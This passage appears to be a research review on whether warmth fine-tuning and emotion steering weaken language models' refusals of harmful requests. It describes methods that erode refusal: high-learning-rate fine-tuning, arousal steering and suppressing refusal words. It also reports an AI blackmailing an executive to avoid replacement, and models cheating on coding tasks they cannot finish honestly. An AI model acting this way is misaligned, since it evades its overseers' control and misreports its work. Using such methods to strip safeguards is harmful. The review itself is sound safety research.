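They give less attention to the best evidence for their claim. They also trained each model on ShareGPT exchanges in which they had made the user's messages blunter but left the chatbot's replies unchanged. The models trained on warm replies had higher unsafe rates than these models in all eight comparisons. On the plain test, the gap ranged from 3.7 points for Mistral to 34.0 for Llama. Since both sets of models learned from the same source, the difference looks like an effect of warmth.

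The scoring method is least reliable in this comparison. Refusals in ChatGPT's unaltered replies tend to use the stock phrases on the list, and rewriting them in the voice of a close friend would remove many of those phrases. The method would therefore miss refusals from the warm models that it would count from the models trained on unaltered replies. The users' messages also differed, so even perfectly accurate scoring wouldn't isolate the effect of warmth.

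The same comparison helps to explain the strangest result, Qwen's fall from 78.5% to 32.1% on the mixed test. The Qwen model trained on unaltered replies scored 30.6%, so the warmth of the replies didn't cause the fall.

### Figures that don't match

The paper's inconsistent scores for one of the original models are a further reason for caution. Cheung and Yang retested the original models in each experiment, using the same 300 plain requests and a setting that removes randomness from the answers, so the results should have been nearly identical. They were close for Mistral, SmolLM3 and Llama, but the original Qwen scored 40.0%, 40.3% and 51.0%.

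That 11-point difference, which involved no training, is larger than the 8.7-point rise Cheung and Yang found after training Qwen on warm ShareGPT replies. On the mixed test, the original Llama scored 97.0% in one experiment and 87.9% in the other two. Some setting must have changed between experiments, so comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons across them.

The other inconsistency is in a table that breaks down Llama's results by type of harm. According to its caption, the table belongs to the warm ShareGPT experiment. Every category has 30 requests, so the average of the ten categories should equal the overall rate:

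| Llama, plain test | Average of the ten categories | Warm ShareGPT experiment | EmpatheticDialogues experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.33 | 95.67 | 94.33 |
| Warm or empathetic training | 89.67 | 56.33 | 89.67 |
| Version designed to be safer | 51.33 | 27.67 | 51.33 |

The averages exactly match those from the EmpatheticDialogues experiment, so the caption is almost certainly wrong. This doesn't affect the overall rates, but a reader who trusted the caption would think Llama complied with every cybercrime request after training on warm rewritten replies. That figure is for the copy trained on EmpatheticDialogues.

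### A third test

In October 2026 a third team, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, published a better-controlled test in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on the same replies rewritten with the Oxford warmth prompt, so any difference between the two copies is probably due to the rewriting.

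The safety test used 700 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions that tend to draw unsafe answers. GPT-4o read each reply and flagged the harmful ones, so the result did not depend on stock phrases. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Original | Trained on unaltered replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 87 | 89 |
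| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 90 | 89 | 86 |

All three warm models were slightly less safe than their originals, by two to four points. Compared with the copies trained on unaltered replies, the warm Llama was five points less safe and the warm DeepSeek three, while the warm Qwen3 was two points safer. On average, the warm models were two points less safe than those copies. With 700 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of three or four points, and only Llama's five-point gap is larger than that, though only slightly.

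The paper's title suggests that warmth is not to blame, which may slightly overstate the results for refusal. The results are compatible with either no effect or a small harmful one, but they make it hard to believe that warm replies alone produce anything like the 35-point rise that Cheung and Yang measured in Qwen after training on EmpatheticDialogues.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the user's mood affects how safely models answer. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to a sample of the questions and gave them to the original Llama and DeepSeek models and two fine-tuned copies of each. Happy remarks produced the lowest or joint-lowest rate of safe answers in all six models. In the original Llama, the rate was 6.5 points lower than for the same questions without emotion. Angry and desperate remarks raised the DeepSeek models' rate of safe answers by 4.0 to 7.5 points.

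This effect comes from the user's cheerful tone. The original models show it too, so warmth training didn't create it. Perhaps a cheerful tone makes a request look innocent, while anger or desperation suggests that somebody may get hurt.

### Why the results differ

The Oxford test and Cheung and Yang's warm ShareGPT test used the same source of conversations and the same rewriting instructions, but differed in nearly everything else that might matter.

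| Feature | Ibrahim and colleagues | Cheung and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the training data | One of six equally sampled types | Unclear |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | Up to 5 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Four, from 3 billion to 8 billion |
| Scoring | GPT-4o judged each reply | Search for stock phrases |

A lack of refusals in the training data would be a natural explanation, since a model that sees hundreds of friendly answers and no friendly refusals might learn that friendly assistants always say yes. Cheung and Yang say their source data contained no harmful prompts and no explicit refusals. But they also say they selected a balanced mix of query types, and refusal is one of the types in the Oxford procedure they were following. Both statements can be true only if they left that type out, and they don't say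 whether they did.

A second dataset from Shi and colleagues gives this explanation weak support. It had 4,803 examples, including questions about safety, all answered by GPT-4o in the warm style. After training on it, Llama gave safe answers 87% of the time, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek did so 89% of the time. Compared with training on warm ShareGPT replies, Llama's rate was eight points higher, DeepSeek's was three points higher, and Qwen3's was the same. The two datasets also differ in size and subject, so the safety questions may not be the reason for the improvement.

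The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Cheung and Yang used a rate 20 times higher than the Oxford researchers did for their four open models, and trained for up to five passes through the data instead of two. Larger steps and more passes are more likely to overwrite what a model learned earlier, including when to refuse. They could also explain why Cheung and Yang found such large changes in both directions.

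Excluding the raw Llama, the choice of models probably matters less. Shi and colleagues found only slight changes in models about as small as Cheung and Yang's. Small size alone therefore doesn't make refusal fragile under warmth training, although some small models may be more fragile than others.

The scoring method may matter most. In the two studies where GPT-4o judged the replies, the largest loss of safety between an original and a warm ShareGPT model was four points, across eight models. In the study that searched the replies for phrases, the changes ranged from a 35-point rise in unsafe answers to a 46-point fall. This doesn't prove that the phrase search caused the wider range, because the learning rate and the data differed too. Cheung and Yang have published their code and data, so another team could easily check by retraining the same models and having a judge read the replies.

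Until somebody does, the judge-scored tests deserve more weight. They suggest that warmth fine-tuning has little or no effect on compliance with harmful requests when the training data come from varied conversations with a chatbot. The only evidence on training with purely emotional conversation comes from Cheung and Yang. The increases they found after training on EmpatheticDialogues are large enough to be worrying even if the scoring exaggerates them.

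### Disguised requests

Researchers have studied jailbreak susceptibility much less. None of these three papers reports a separate result for disguised requests. Cheung and Yang's mixed test comes closest, but they give a single score for its attack-style and plain prompts together. After warm ShareGPT training, SmolLM3 gave 25 more unsafe answers on that test, and there is no way to tell how many were responses to attack-style prompts.

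In seven cases, training raised the unsafe rate on the plain test, and in six of these the rate on the mixed test rose less or fell. This is weak evidence against the idea that warmth acts like a good mood and lowers a model's scrutiny, which should weaken refusals more on disguised requests than on plain ones. The evidence is weak because the original SmolLM3, Qwen and Mistral already gave unsafe answers to between 67% and 78% of the mixed prompts, which left less room for an increase.

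Cheung and Yang also ran a pilot in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages. The attack succeeded in 3 of 50 conversations with a warm model and 1 of 50 with their safer version. They rightly say that these numbers are too small to support a conclusion, and they report no figure for the original model.

The pilot used a model trained to recognise harmful answers instead of searching for phrases. This method found far fewer failures in the warm model than the phrase search had found in any warm model on the plain test. The prompts were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is another sign that the phrase search may overcount.

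### Longer conversations with companion chatbots

Two recent studies have tested companion chatbots over many messages, which is how people use them. In one, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios and collected 1,674 exchanges. They found that its supportive or mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour. This resembles sycophancy more than granting a harmful request, since the chatbot can make things worse by approving of what the user is already doing.

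In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on ten models. They built 1,300 situations, each with a simulated user and a companion character designed to suit that user's needs. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, instructed to press for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, and the model under test played the companion without being told what the test was about. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations.

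On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations turned unsafe, compared with 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna but 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, so playing a companion doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe.

The study can't show whether warmth contributed to these failures, because every model played a companion and none played a neutral assistant in the same situations. It also counts failures other than harmful compliance. Its 13 categories include self-harm and hate speech, but also ways a companion can mistreat the user, such as manipulation, control and infidelity. GPT-5.6 Luna had a very low failure rate overall but failed in 27% of the conversations about infidelity.

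It does show that single-message tests miss many unsafe conversations. Only 16% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe did so at the companion's first reply. Apart from the small pilot, all the tests of warmth training described above covered only the first reply.

One might conclude that users gradually wear a companion down, as the human evidence on politeness would suggest, but the timing doesn't fit. From the figures that Liao and colleagues give, one can work out roughly how many of all the seven-turn conversations first became unsafe at each point:

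| Companion's reply | Conversations first becoming unsafe, per reply |
|---|---|
| First | 4.6% |
| Second and third | 5.6% |
| Fourth and fifth | 3.9% |
| Sixth and seventh | 2.2% |

The risk of failure peaked at the second and third replies and then declined, whereas later replies should have been riskier if persistence wore the models down. Some of the decline is expected, because the models or situations most prone to failure drop out of the count early. But much of the increase in failures with conversation length may simply reflect the greater number of opportunities to fail.

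## Steering a model toward happiness, love or calm

Warmth fine-tuning can change much else about a model, which is one reason its effect on refusals is hard to determine. Steering is narrower because it can push a trained model towards a single emotion without retraining it. It also tests the argument from mood more directly, since if that argument is right, pushing a model towards happiness should weaken its refusals.

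An experiment in 2023 seemed to strongly confirm the prediction, but later results are mixed. Steering Claude toward pleasant emotions made it more sycophantic but less likely to blackmail. In some smaller models, refusal seems to depend more on an emotion's level of arousal than on how pleasant it is.

### How researchers find an emotion in a model

Researchers usually find an emotion direction by subtracting a model's average activation on neutral texts, Dₙ, from its average on texts that express the emotion, Dₑ. If h(x) is the activation that a text x produces at a given layer, the direction is:

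vₑ = (1/|Dₑ|) Σ h(x) − (1/|Dₙ|) Σ h(x)

Here |Dₑ| and |Dₙ| are the numbers of emotional and neutral texts, and each sum runs over its own set. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (5, 2) on joyful texts and (1, 2) on neutral ones, the joy direction is (4, 0). Steering towards joy with a strength of 0.5 then turns an activation of (1, 3) into (3, 3).

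Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a variant of this method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, rather than the average for neutral text as in the formula above. This removes whatever the emotional stories have in common.

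The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In a message from a user who had taken a painkiller for back pain, raising only the stated dose made the "afraid" direction more active. The directions also respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters as readily as to those the assistant expresses. Whether a steered model is in anything like a mood is therefore a separate question.

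### Happiness and harmful requests

*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 500 harmful instructions to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, which Meta had trained to reject them. The model complied with none without steering, none when steered towards sadness, and all 500 when steered towards happiness. While steered towards happiness, it answered a question about how to kill someone by saying it was thrilled to help. The researchers noted that people also comply with requests more when they are in a good mood.

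The sadness condition makes this result more convincing, since steering the model towards sadness did not break its refusals. But happiness is more pleasant than sadness and usually more energetic, as the model's gushing replies suggest, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The jump from 0% to 100% also suggests that the steering was very strong, so it may have little in common with giving a chatbot a cheerful manner.

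### Love, calm and sycophancy in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude but did not repeat that test. In their scenarios, a user makes a highly unlikely claim and the model should disagree without being unkind. They also scored harshness, meaning needless criticism or negativity.

Steering the model toward happiness, love or calm increased sycophancy. Steering it away from any of the three reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. Steering it toward desperation, anger or fear also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

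In one example, a user says that their paintings predict the future, that they painted a flood six months before it happened, and that they are now scared to paint disasters. The replies below come from steering with a strength of 0.1, or a tenth of the average size of the model's activations.

| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Politely explains coincidence and selective memory, suggests a way to test the claim, and acknowledges the user's fear |
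| Towards loving | Calls the art "a profound gift" and suggests painting hopeful scenes |
| Away from loving | Makes much the same case as the unsteered reply, but bluntly and without mentioning the fear |
| Away from calm | Swears, tells the user they are having a breakdown, and orders them in capitals to see a psychiatrist |

The unsteered reply was both kind and honest. Steering toward "loving" removed the honesty, while steering away from it removed the kindness but left the argument almost intact. The tradeoff between sycophancy and harshness may therefore come from steering along this direction rather than from warmth itself, since the model could disagree warmly without steering.

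The result, obtained by a different method, supports the Oxford finding that warmth training increases sycophancy. But steering toward calm also increased sycophancy, and a calm reply isn't necessarily warm, so perhaps any pleasant emotion has this effect.

The loving direction was also active in unsteered conversations. When a user described messages from their late grandfather through flickering lights, the direction was strongly active while Claude called the experience meaningful and less active while Claude gently raised doubts. This is weaker evidence than the steering, because the direction was active in all 12 emotional situations the researchers tried, including a break-in and a forgotten birthday. It therefore seems to accompany sympathy in general, whether or not the sympathy goes too far.

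After Claude had learned to predict text, Anthropic's further training reduced its activity along directions such as playful, exuberant and enthusiastic, and increased it along reflective, brooding and gloomy. Before this further training, the model responded to being told it was basically perfect by writing that it was flattered. Afterwards, it wrote that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the shift may come from training against sycophantic enthusiasm and defensiveness. A developer who then makes such a model more exuberant might undo some of that training, though nobody has shown that the emotional shift makes the model franker.

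### Blackmail and cheating

In two further tests on Claude, steering toward good feelings reduced other kinds of misconduct, which suggests that such feelings don't make a model worse in general.

In the first scenario, the model plays an office assistant called Alex. It learns from company emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs. Steering towards calm with a strength of 0.05 reduced this to 0%, while steering towards desperation raised it to 72%.

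Steering the model towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of an emotion can't explain the results. A simple rule that relaxed models behave better can't explain them either, because steering away from nervousness increased blackmail. In those runs, the model sounded confident and expressed few moral doubts.

The other test gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, so it had to either cheat or admit failure. Averaged over seven tasks, it cheated about 65% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from calm, and about 10% of the time when they steered it strongly towards calm. Desperation had the opposite effect, with Claude cheating about 5% of the time when steered away from it and about 70% of the time when steered towards it.

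Steering Claude toward calm made it less likely to threaten an executive but more likely to agree with a deluded user, so the same emotion can improve some behavior and worsen other behavior. The blackmail and cheating tests don't measure compliance with harmful requests, because nobody asks the model to blackmail or cheat.

Steering towards different unpleasant emotions also has different effects. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model chose a harmful option over a harmless one far more often when steered towards pain than towards sadness or fear. The model answered 138 of 200 factual recall questions correctly under pain steering and 137 without steering, so general confusion doesn't explain the change.

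### What replications found

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, but they have found similar directions in models that anyone can download. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the main dimension along which emotions varied correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.81 in Claude. In the Gemma model, however, valence was clear in the early layers but collapsed towards the later ones.

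*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from five families. Steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters, but their emotional structure differed in kind from that of the largest models. Steering also had odd side effects, with Qwen producing Chinese words and Gemma producing emoji.

Arousal has replicated less well than valence. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found a strong valence dimension at every layer it examined. The next most important dimension separated spiteful and stubborn emotions from peaceful and nostalgic ones, which isn't quite the same as separating high arousal from low.

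The same project repeated the blackmail test, with 100 runs in each condition:

| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 86% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 82% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 91% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 89% |

The effects in Gemma all go in the same direction as Claude's but are much smaller. Chance could easily produce the four-point difference between calm and no steering, and the nine-point gap between the two calm conditions falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Gemma blackmailed so often without steering that desperation could raise the rate only slightly, though calm could have lowered it a lot.

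One replication contradicts an Anthropic finding relevant to harmful requests. Sofroniew and colleagues had asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Steering Claude towards "blissful" while it read half of the activities raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points. Most of the activities were harmless, so this average can't show whether steering made fraud more appealing to Claude.

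Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* and found that pleasant emotions lowered the average score. According to Hong, this is because they made the model give lower scores to the unsafe, misaligned and unpleasant activities. Of the 35 emotions tested, 32 had the opposite effect to what the Claude results would predict.

The reversal was consistent but tiny. Steering towards "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, while the gap between the model's most and least preferred categories was 689 points. Hong also steered at a single layer, whereas Anthropic's researchers steered at several. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that steering a model towards happiness increases its preference for harmful tasks.

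### Separating pleasantness from activation

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate valence from arousal, the two differences between happiness and sadness that the 2023 experiment had left combined. They made directions for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1-8B, using the formula given earlier and a large collection of labelled texts, and asked the model to rate each emotion word on both valence and arousal. From these ratings they calculated two directions at right angles to each other, one for each dimension, and steered along them separately.

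Arousal had a clearer effect on refusal than valence did. The unsteered model refused 86.5% of harmful requests from HarmBench. Raising arousal with a strength of 0.30 reduced this to 59.5%, and lowering it by the same amount increased it to 93.5%. (Sun and colleagues scale their strengths differently from Anthropic, so the two sets of strengths aren't comparable.) A judge model identified the refusals, rather than a search for stock phrases. Valence also affected refusal, but less consistently across sets of requests.

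Results at higher strengths are hard to interpret because the model stops writing sensibly. With arousal raised by 0.45, it refused only about 5% of harmful requests, but steering along the arousal direction at that strength garbled between 29% and 71% of replies, and lowering valence garbled between 84% and 94%. A garbled reply isn't a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone cause harm either. Up to a strength of 0.20, the model still worked normally. Less than 2% of replies were garbled, and scores in mathematics and following instructions fell by less than two points. Steering had a real but modest effect in this range, with refusals falling to 82.5% when arousal was raised by 0.10.

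The best evidence that garbling doesn't explain the effect comes from Qwen3-14B. It needed much stronger steering than Llama, but at a strength of 3.0 its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% while only 0.5% of its replies were garbled. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by the same amount, with 17% of its replies garbled.

Steering along nine random directions changed Llama's refusals by at most two or three points. This suggests that the emotional content of the steering mattered, although *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) report that directions unrelated to emotion can also weaken refusal.

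Lowering arousal made Llama refuse more harmful requests, but it also made it refuse far more harmless ones. When Sun and colleagues lowered arousal by 0.45, refusals of harmful HarmBench requests rose from about 86% without steering to about 94%. Refusals of XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless rose from 8% to 86%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from about 78 points to about 8. Valence had a similar effect on XSTest. Lowering it by 0.30 raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and raising it by 0.30 reduced them to 2%.

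Sun and colleagues also measured sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which the user first gives an opinion. The score is the share of answers that match that opinion.

| Questions | Arousal lowered by 0.30 | No steering | Arousal raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 61% | 78% | 84% (by 0.30) |
| Philosophy | 65% | 69% | 71% (by 0.25) |

On a third set of questions, about research on language technology, lowering arousal reduced agreement from 97% to 84%. Changing valence again had inconsistent effects. Lowering it by 0.30 cut agreement on the politics questions from 78% to 47%, the largest change, but on the technology questions both raising and lowering it reduced agreement.

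These scores are a looser measure of sycophancy than the Oxford test. Many of the questions have no correct answer, and a model counts as agreeing with the user even if it would have chosen the same option anyway. This may be part of the reason why steering Claude towards calm increased sycophancy, while lowering arousal in Llama reduced it. Calm is also pleasant, and in Claude its pleasantness may have had more effect than its low arousal.

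### Why opening words might matter

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call lexical mediation, for why a direction derived from words such as "joy" and "grief" affects whether a model helps with a crime. Refusals and helpful answers tend to open with different words. In Llama, 77% of refusals contained "I can't" and no helpful answers did, while 19% of helpful answers contained "Here". Refusal words are slightly closer to the unpleasant, subdued side of the model's emotional space, so pushing the model towards excitement makes them less likely. Because each word a model writes affects the next, a different opening can lead to a different answer.

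The model's opening words change as the explanation predicts. The table shows how often the model's most likely first word in reply to a harmful request was a refusal word, and how often the model went on to refuse.

| Change in arousal | Refusal word likeliest to come first | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 97% | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 94% | 90.0% |
| None | 91% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 88% | 82.5% |
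| +0.30 | 68% | 59.5% |

The correlation between the two columns doesn't by itself show that the words cause the refusals, because a model that complied for some other reason would also stop opening with "I can't". So Sun and colleagues disrupted the model's adjustments to the likelihood of 21 typical opening words as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while disrupting 21 random words had no effect. The opening words evidently matter, although some of the fall may have come from disrupting words as common as "I" and "no", which a model uses for much besides refusing.

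They conclude that the effect of steering also collapses when the 21 words are restricted. But lowering arousal by 0.10 raised refusals by 18 points with the restriction, from 26.0% to 44.0%, and by only 3.5 points without it, from 86.5% to 90.0%. This doesn't refute the explanation, because steering may still have influenced the first word, but the experiment supports it less than they suggest.

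Lexical mediation also doesn't explain why arousal should matter more than valence. In the average positions that Sun and colleagues report, refusal words and helpful words are about three times further apart in valence than in arousal. However, the angle they give for the same difference implies that arousal dominates, so one of the figures may be wrong. Lexical mediation also makes the sycophancy results hard to explain, because steering changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which it can answer by picking an option without writing "I can't" or "Here".

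In Llama, the refusal direction lies almost at right angles to both emotional dimensions, so emotional steering hardly affects it. Steering along the refusal direction itself has a stronger effect. At a strength of 0.30, it reduced refusals of harmful requests to 2%, compared with about 59% for arousal. Sun and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may be at work. Lexical mediation probably explains part of how emotional steering can tip a model that is close to the line between refusing and helping.

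The same account may explain how emotions in a user's message affect refusals. When Sun and colleagues put a gloomy sentence such as "Your friend Bob is sick" before a request, the model's activations moved towards unpleasantness and low arousal. The sentence that moved them furthest raised refusals by 30%. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that happy remarks made the same Llama model answer less safely. However, their angry and desperate remarks made DeepSeek answer more safely. Anger and desperation are high-arousal emotions, so unpleasantness seems to explain that result better than low arousal does.

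### Excited warmth and calm warmth

Developers can make a chatbot warm in more than one way. It might greet every message with delight and exclamation marks, or it might be a patient, caring listener. Llama's own ratings, on scales from −1 to 1, show how the emotions behind these manners differ:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Love | 0.85 | 0.70 |
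| Caring | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Relief | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Excitement and caring are almost equally pleasant, but caring involves less than half as much activation. If Sun and colleagues' results carry over to personas, an excited chatbot should refuse fewer harmful requests than a calm, caring one, even if users find the two equally warm. The calm one might also refuse more harmless requests.

This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues steered the activations directly and did not test models trained or prompted to sound excited or caring. The Oxford experiment is compatible with the inference. The instructions for those warm replies called for empathy and validation, which sound more like caring than excitement, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But the same result would be expected if a persona's arousal made no difference.

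The strongest evidence against the inference comes from the same paper, in which Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with the original directions for six single emotions. All six increased refusals. At a strength of 0.20, excitement raised the refusal rate from 86.5% to 94.0%, joy to 95.5% and sadness to 96.0%. Joy is both pleasant and activated, so on their account it should have lowered refusals, as happiness did in 2023.

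This may be because of how they made the directions. They produced each single-emotion direction by subtracting neutral text, so it includes whatever separates emotional text in general from neutral text. Their calculation of the valence and arousal directions removed that common part. If emotional text in general pushes Llama towards refusing, that could outweigh the effect of joy or excitement's high arousal. An excited persona would presumably have both effects and, judging by the single-emotion results, might refuse more often.

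It is also doubtful whether the arousal direction represents what people mean by arousal. Sun and colleagues compared the positions of 44,728 English words with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Steering towards low arousal made the model's writing only 0.16 points calmer on a five-point scale, yet at its strongest it made the model refuse most harmless requests. It also made the word "no" more likely. The low end of the direction may have more to do with saying no than with being calm, in which case a soothing chatbot would not show the same effects.

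A model's tone is also an unreliable guide to its activations. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it cheated more often on programming tasks, but in the example they describe, its writing showed no clear sign of emotion. Conversely, a chatbot that has learned to write exclamation marks may have changed little in its activations. To test whether tone affects refusals, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a model on equally warm replies, one on excited replies and the other on calm ones, and count how often each refuses harmful and harmless requests.

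## Whether any change to a model would weaken refusal as much

If a chatbot refuses fewer harmful requests after a developer trains it to be warm, the cause could be the warmth or it could be the additional training, whatever its purpose. If training the chatbot on tax forms would have reduced its refusals just as much, warmth isn't the cause.

There is plenty of evidence that changes unrelated to warmth can also weaken refusal. Researchers have weakened it by training models on mathematics and by steering them to write in a data format. But the size of the effect varies enormously, and some harmless changes don't weaken refusal at all. A fair test therefore has to compare warmth training with the same training without the warmth.

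### Harmless fine-tuning

The finding comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took two models that refused almost all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on three popular collections of instructions and helpful answers. Two of the collections, Alpaca and Dolly, contain ordinary text tasks, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about pictures. They then gave the models 330 plainly harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and GPT-4 scored each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst score.

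| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

A single pass through the data caused these rises. Training on 100 openly harmful examples did much more damage, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 91.8%. But a developer who only wanted a more useful model could still make it considerably less safe without noticing.

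Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly test on one Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. Training substantially increased the average harmfulness of all three, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the GSM8K school mathematics problems also made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B considerably less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more.

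The largest losses come from training models to reason at length before they answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested a range of published reasoning models trained on mathematics, code or similar problems. Before that training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts. Afterwards, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95%, and one of the affected models had been trained on just 1,000 examples. Despite the paper's title, the prompts were plain requests, so the results measure harmful compliance and not jailbreak susceptibility. The threshold for an unsafe answer was also low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only fives.

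In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect when somebody was steering them and to name the concept involved. Before this training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a sample of 100 AdvBench requests. Afterwards it complied with 23%, without any steering. Half of the training examples were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, included to preserve the model's general abilities. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca weakened refusal, so these examples may have added to the loss of refusal here.

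### Models that still recognise harm

In these cases, the models that refuse less have mostly not become worse at recognising harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable in models' activations after harmless fine-tuning, but the models' tendency to comply had increased.

Yong and Bach found much the same in reasoning models. The models correctly classified 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe. In their written reasoning, they often noted that a request was harmful or illegal but then assumed, without any evidence in the request, that the user had a legitimate purpose. Such reasoning preceded a substantial share of the unsafe answers. The researchers searched one model's training data for the phrases it typically used to excuse requests and didn't find them, so it had not simply copied the habit.

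Refusals could fall after warmth training for the same reason. A model might still identify harmful requests as reliably as before but help anyway, because the training had made it more willing to do whatever users ask.

### Comparing warmth with other training

Both the Oxford researchers and Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on the same set of harmful requests. Warmth training raised the model's compliance from 1.0% to 1.3%, while training it to detect steering raised compliance from 1% to 23%. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that warmth is not a special threat to refusal, since a task unrelated to friendliness weakened refusal much more.

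The Oxford result also limits the rival explanation, because it shows that fine-tuning can leave refusal intact. Two features of that experiment may have protected the models. The first is its low learning rate. Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. This makes it more plausible that Cheung and Yang's much higher learning rate contributed to the larger changes they found.

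The Oxford data also included refusals, which evidently help a model keep refusing harmful requests, though by very different amounts. In Yong and Bach's study, adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%.

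Most of the increases Cheung and Yang found would be no larger than those harmless training can cause, even if their phrase search had counted every refusal correctly. Training on their warm ShareGPT replies raised the unsafe rate on plain requests by 13.7 points in SmolLM3 and 8.7 in Qwen. In the 2023 experiments, training on Alpaca or Dolly raised the rate of the most harmful replies by 11.5 to 26.3 points.

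The copies that Cheung and Yang trained on ChatGPT's unaltered replies had lower unsafe rates than the original models in all eight comparisons. This is some evidence that not every change to a model weakens refusal as much as training for warmth does. Ordinary training may have improved safety, and the warm replies may have undone some of the improvement. But these copies may just have learned to word their refusals in phrases that the search could find, without refusing more often.

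Shi and colleagues' judge-scored test avoids this problem. Qwen3 lost slightly more safety when trained on unaltered replies than when trained on warm ones, so training alone can explain its whole loss. In Llama and DeepSeek, any separate effect of warmth was a few points.

### Steering towards a file format

Steering raises the same question, because pushing a model in any direction might disturb its refusals. An ideal test would steer it towards something with no moral or emotional content.

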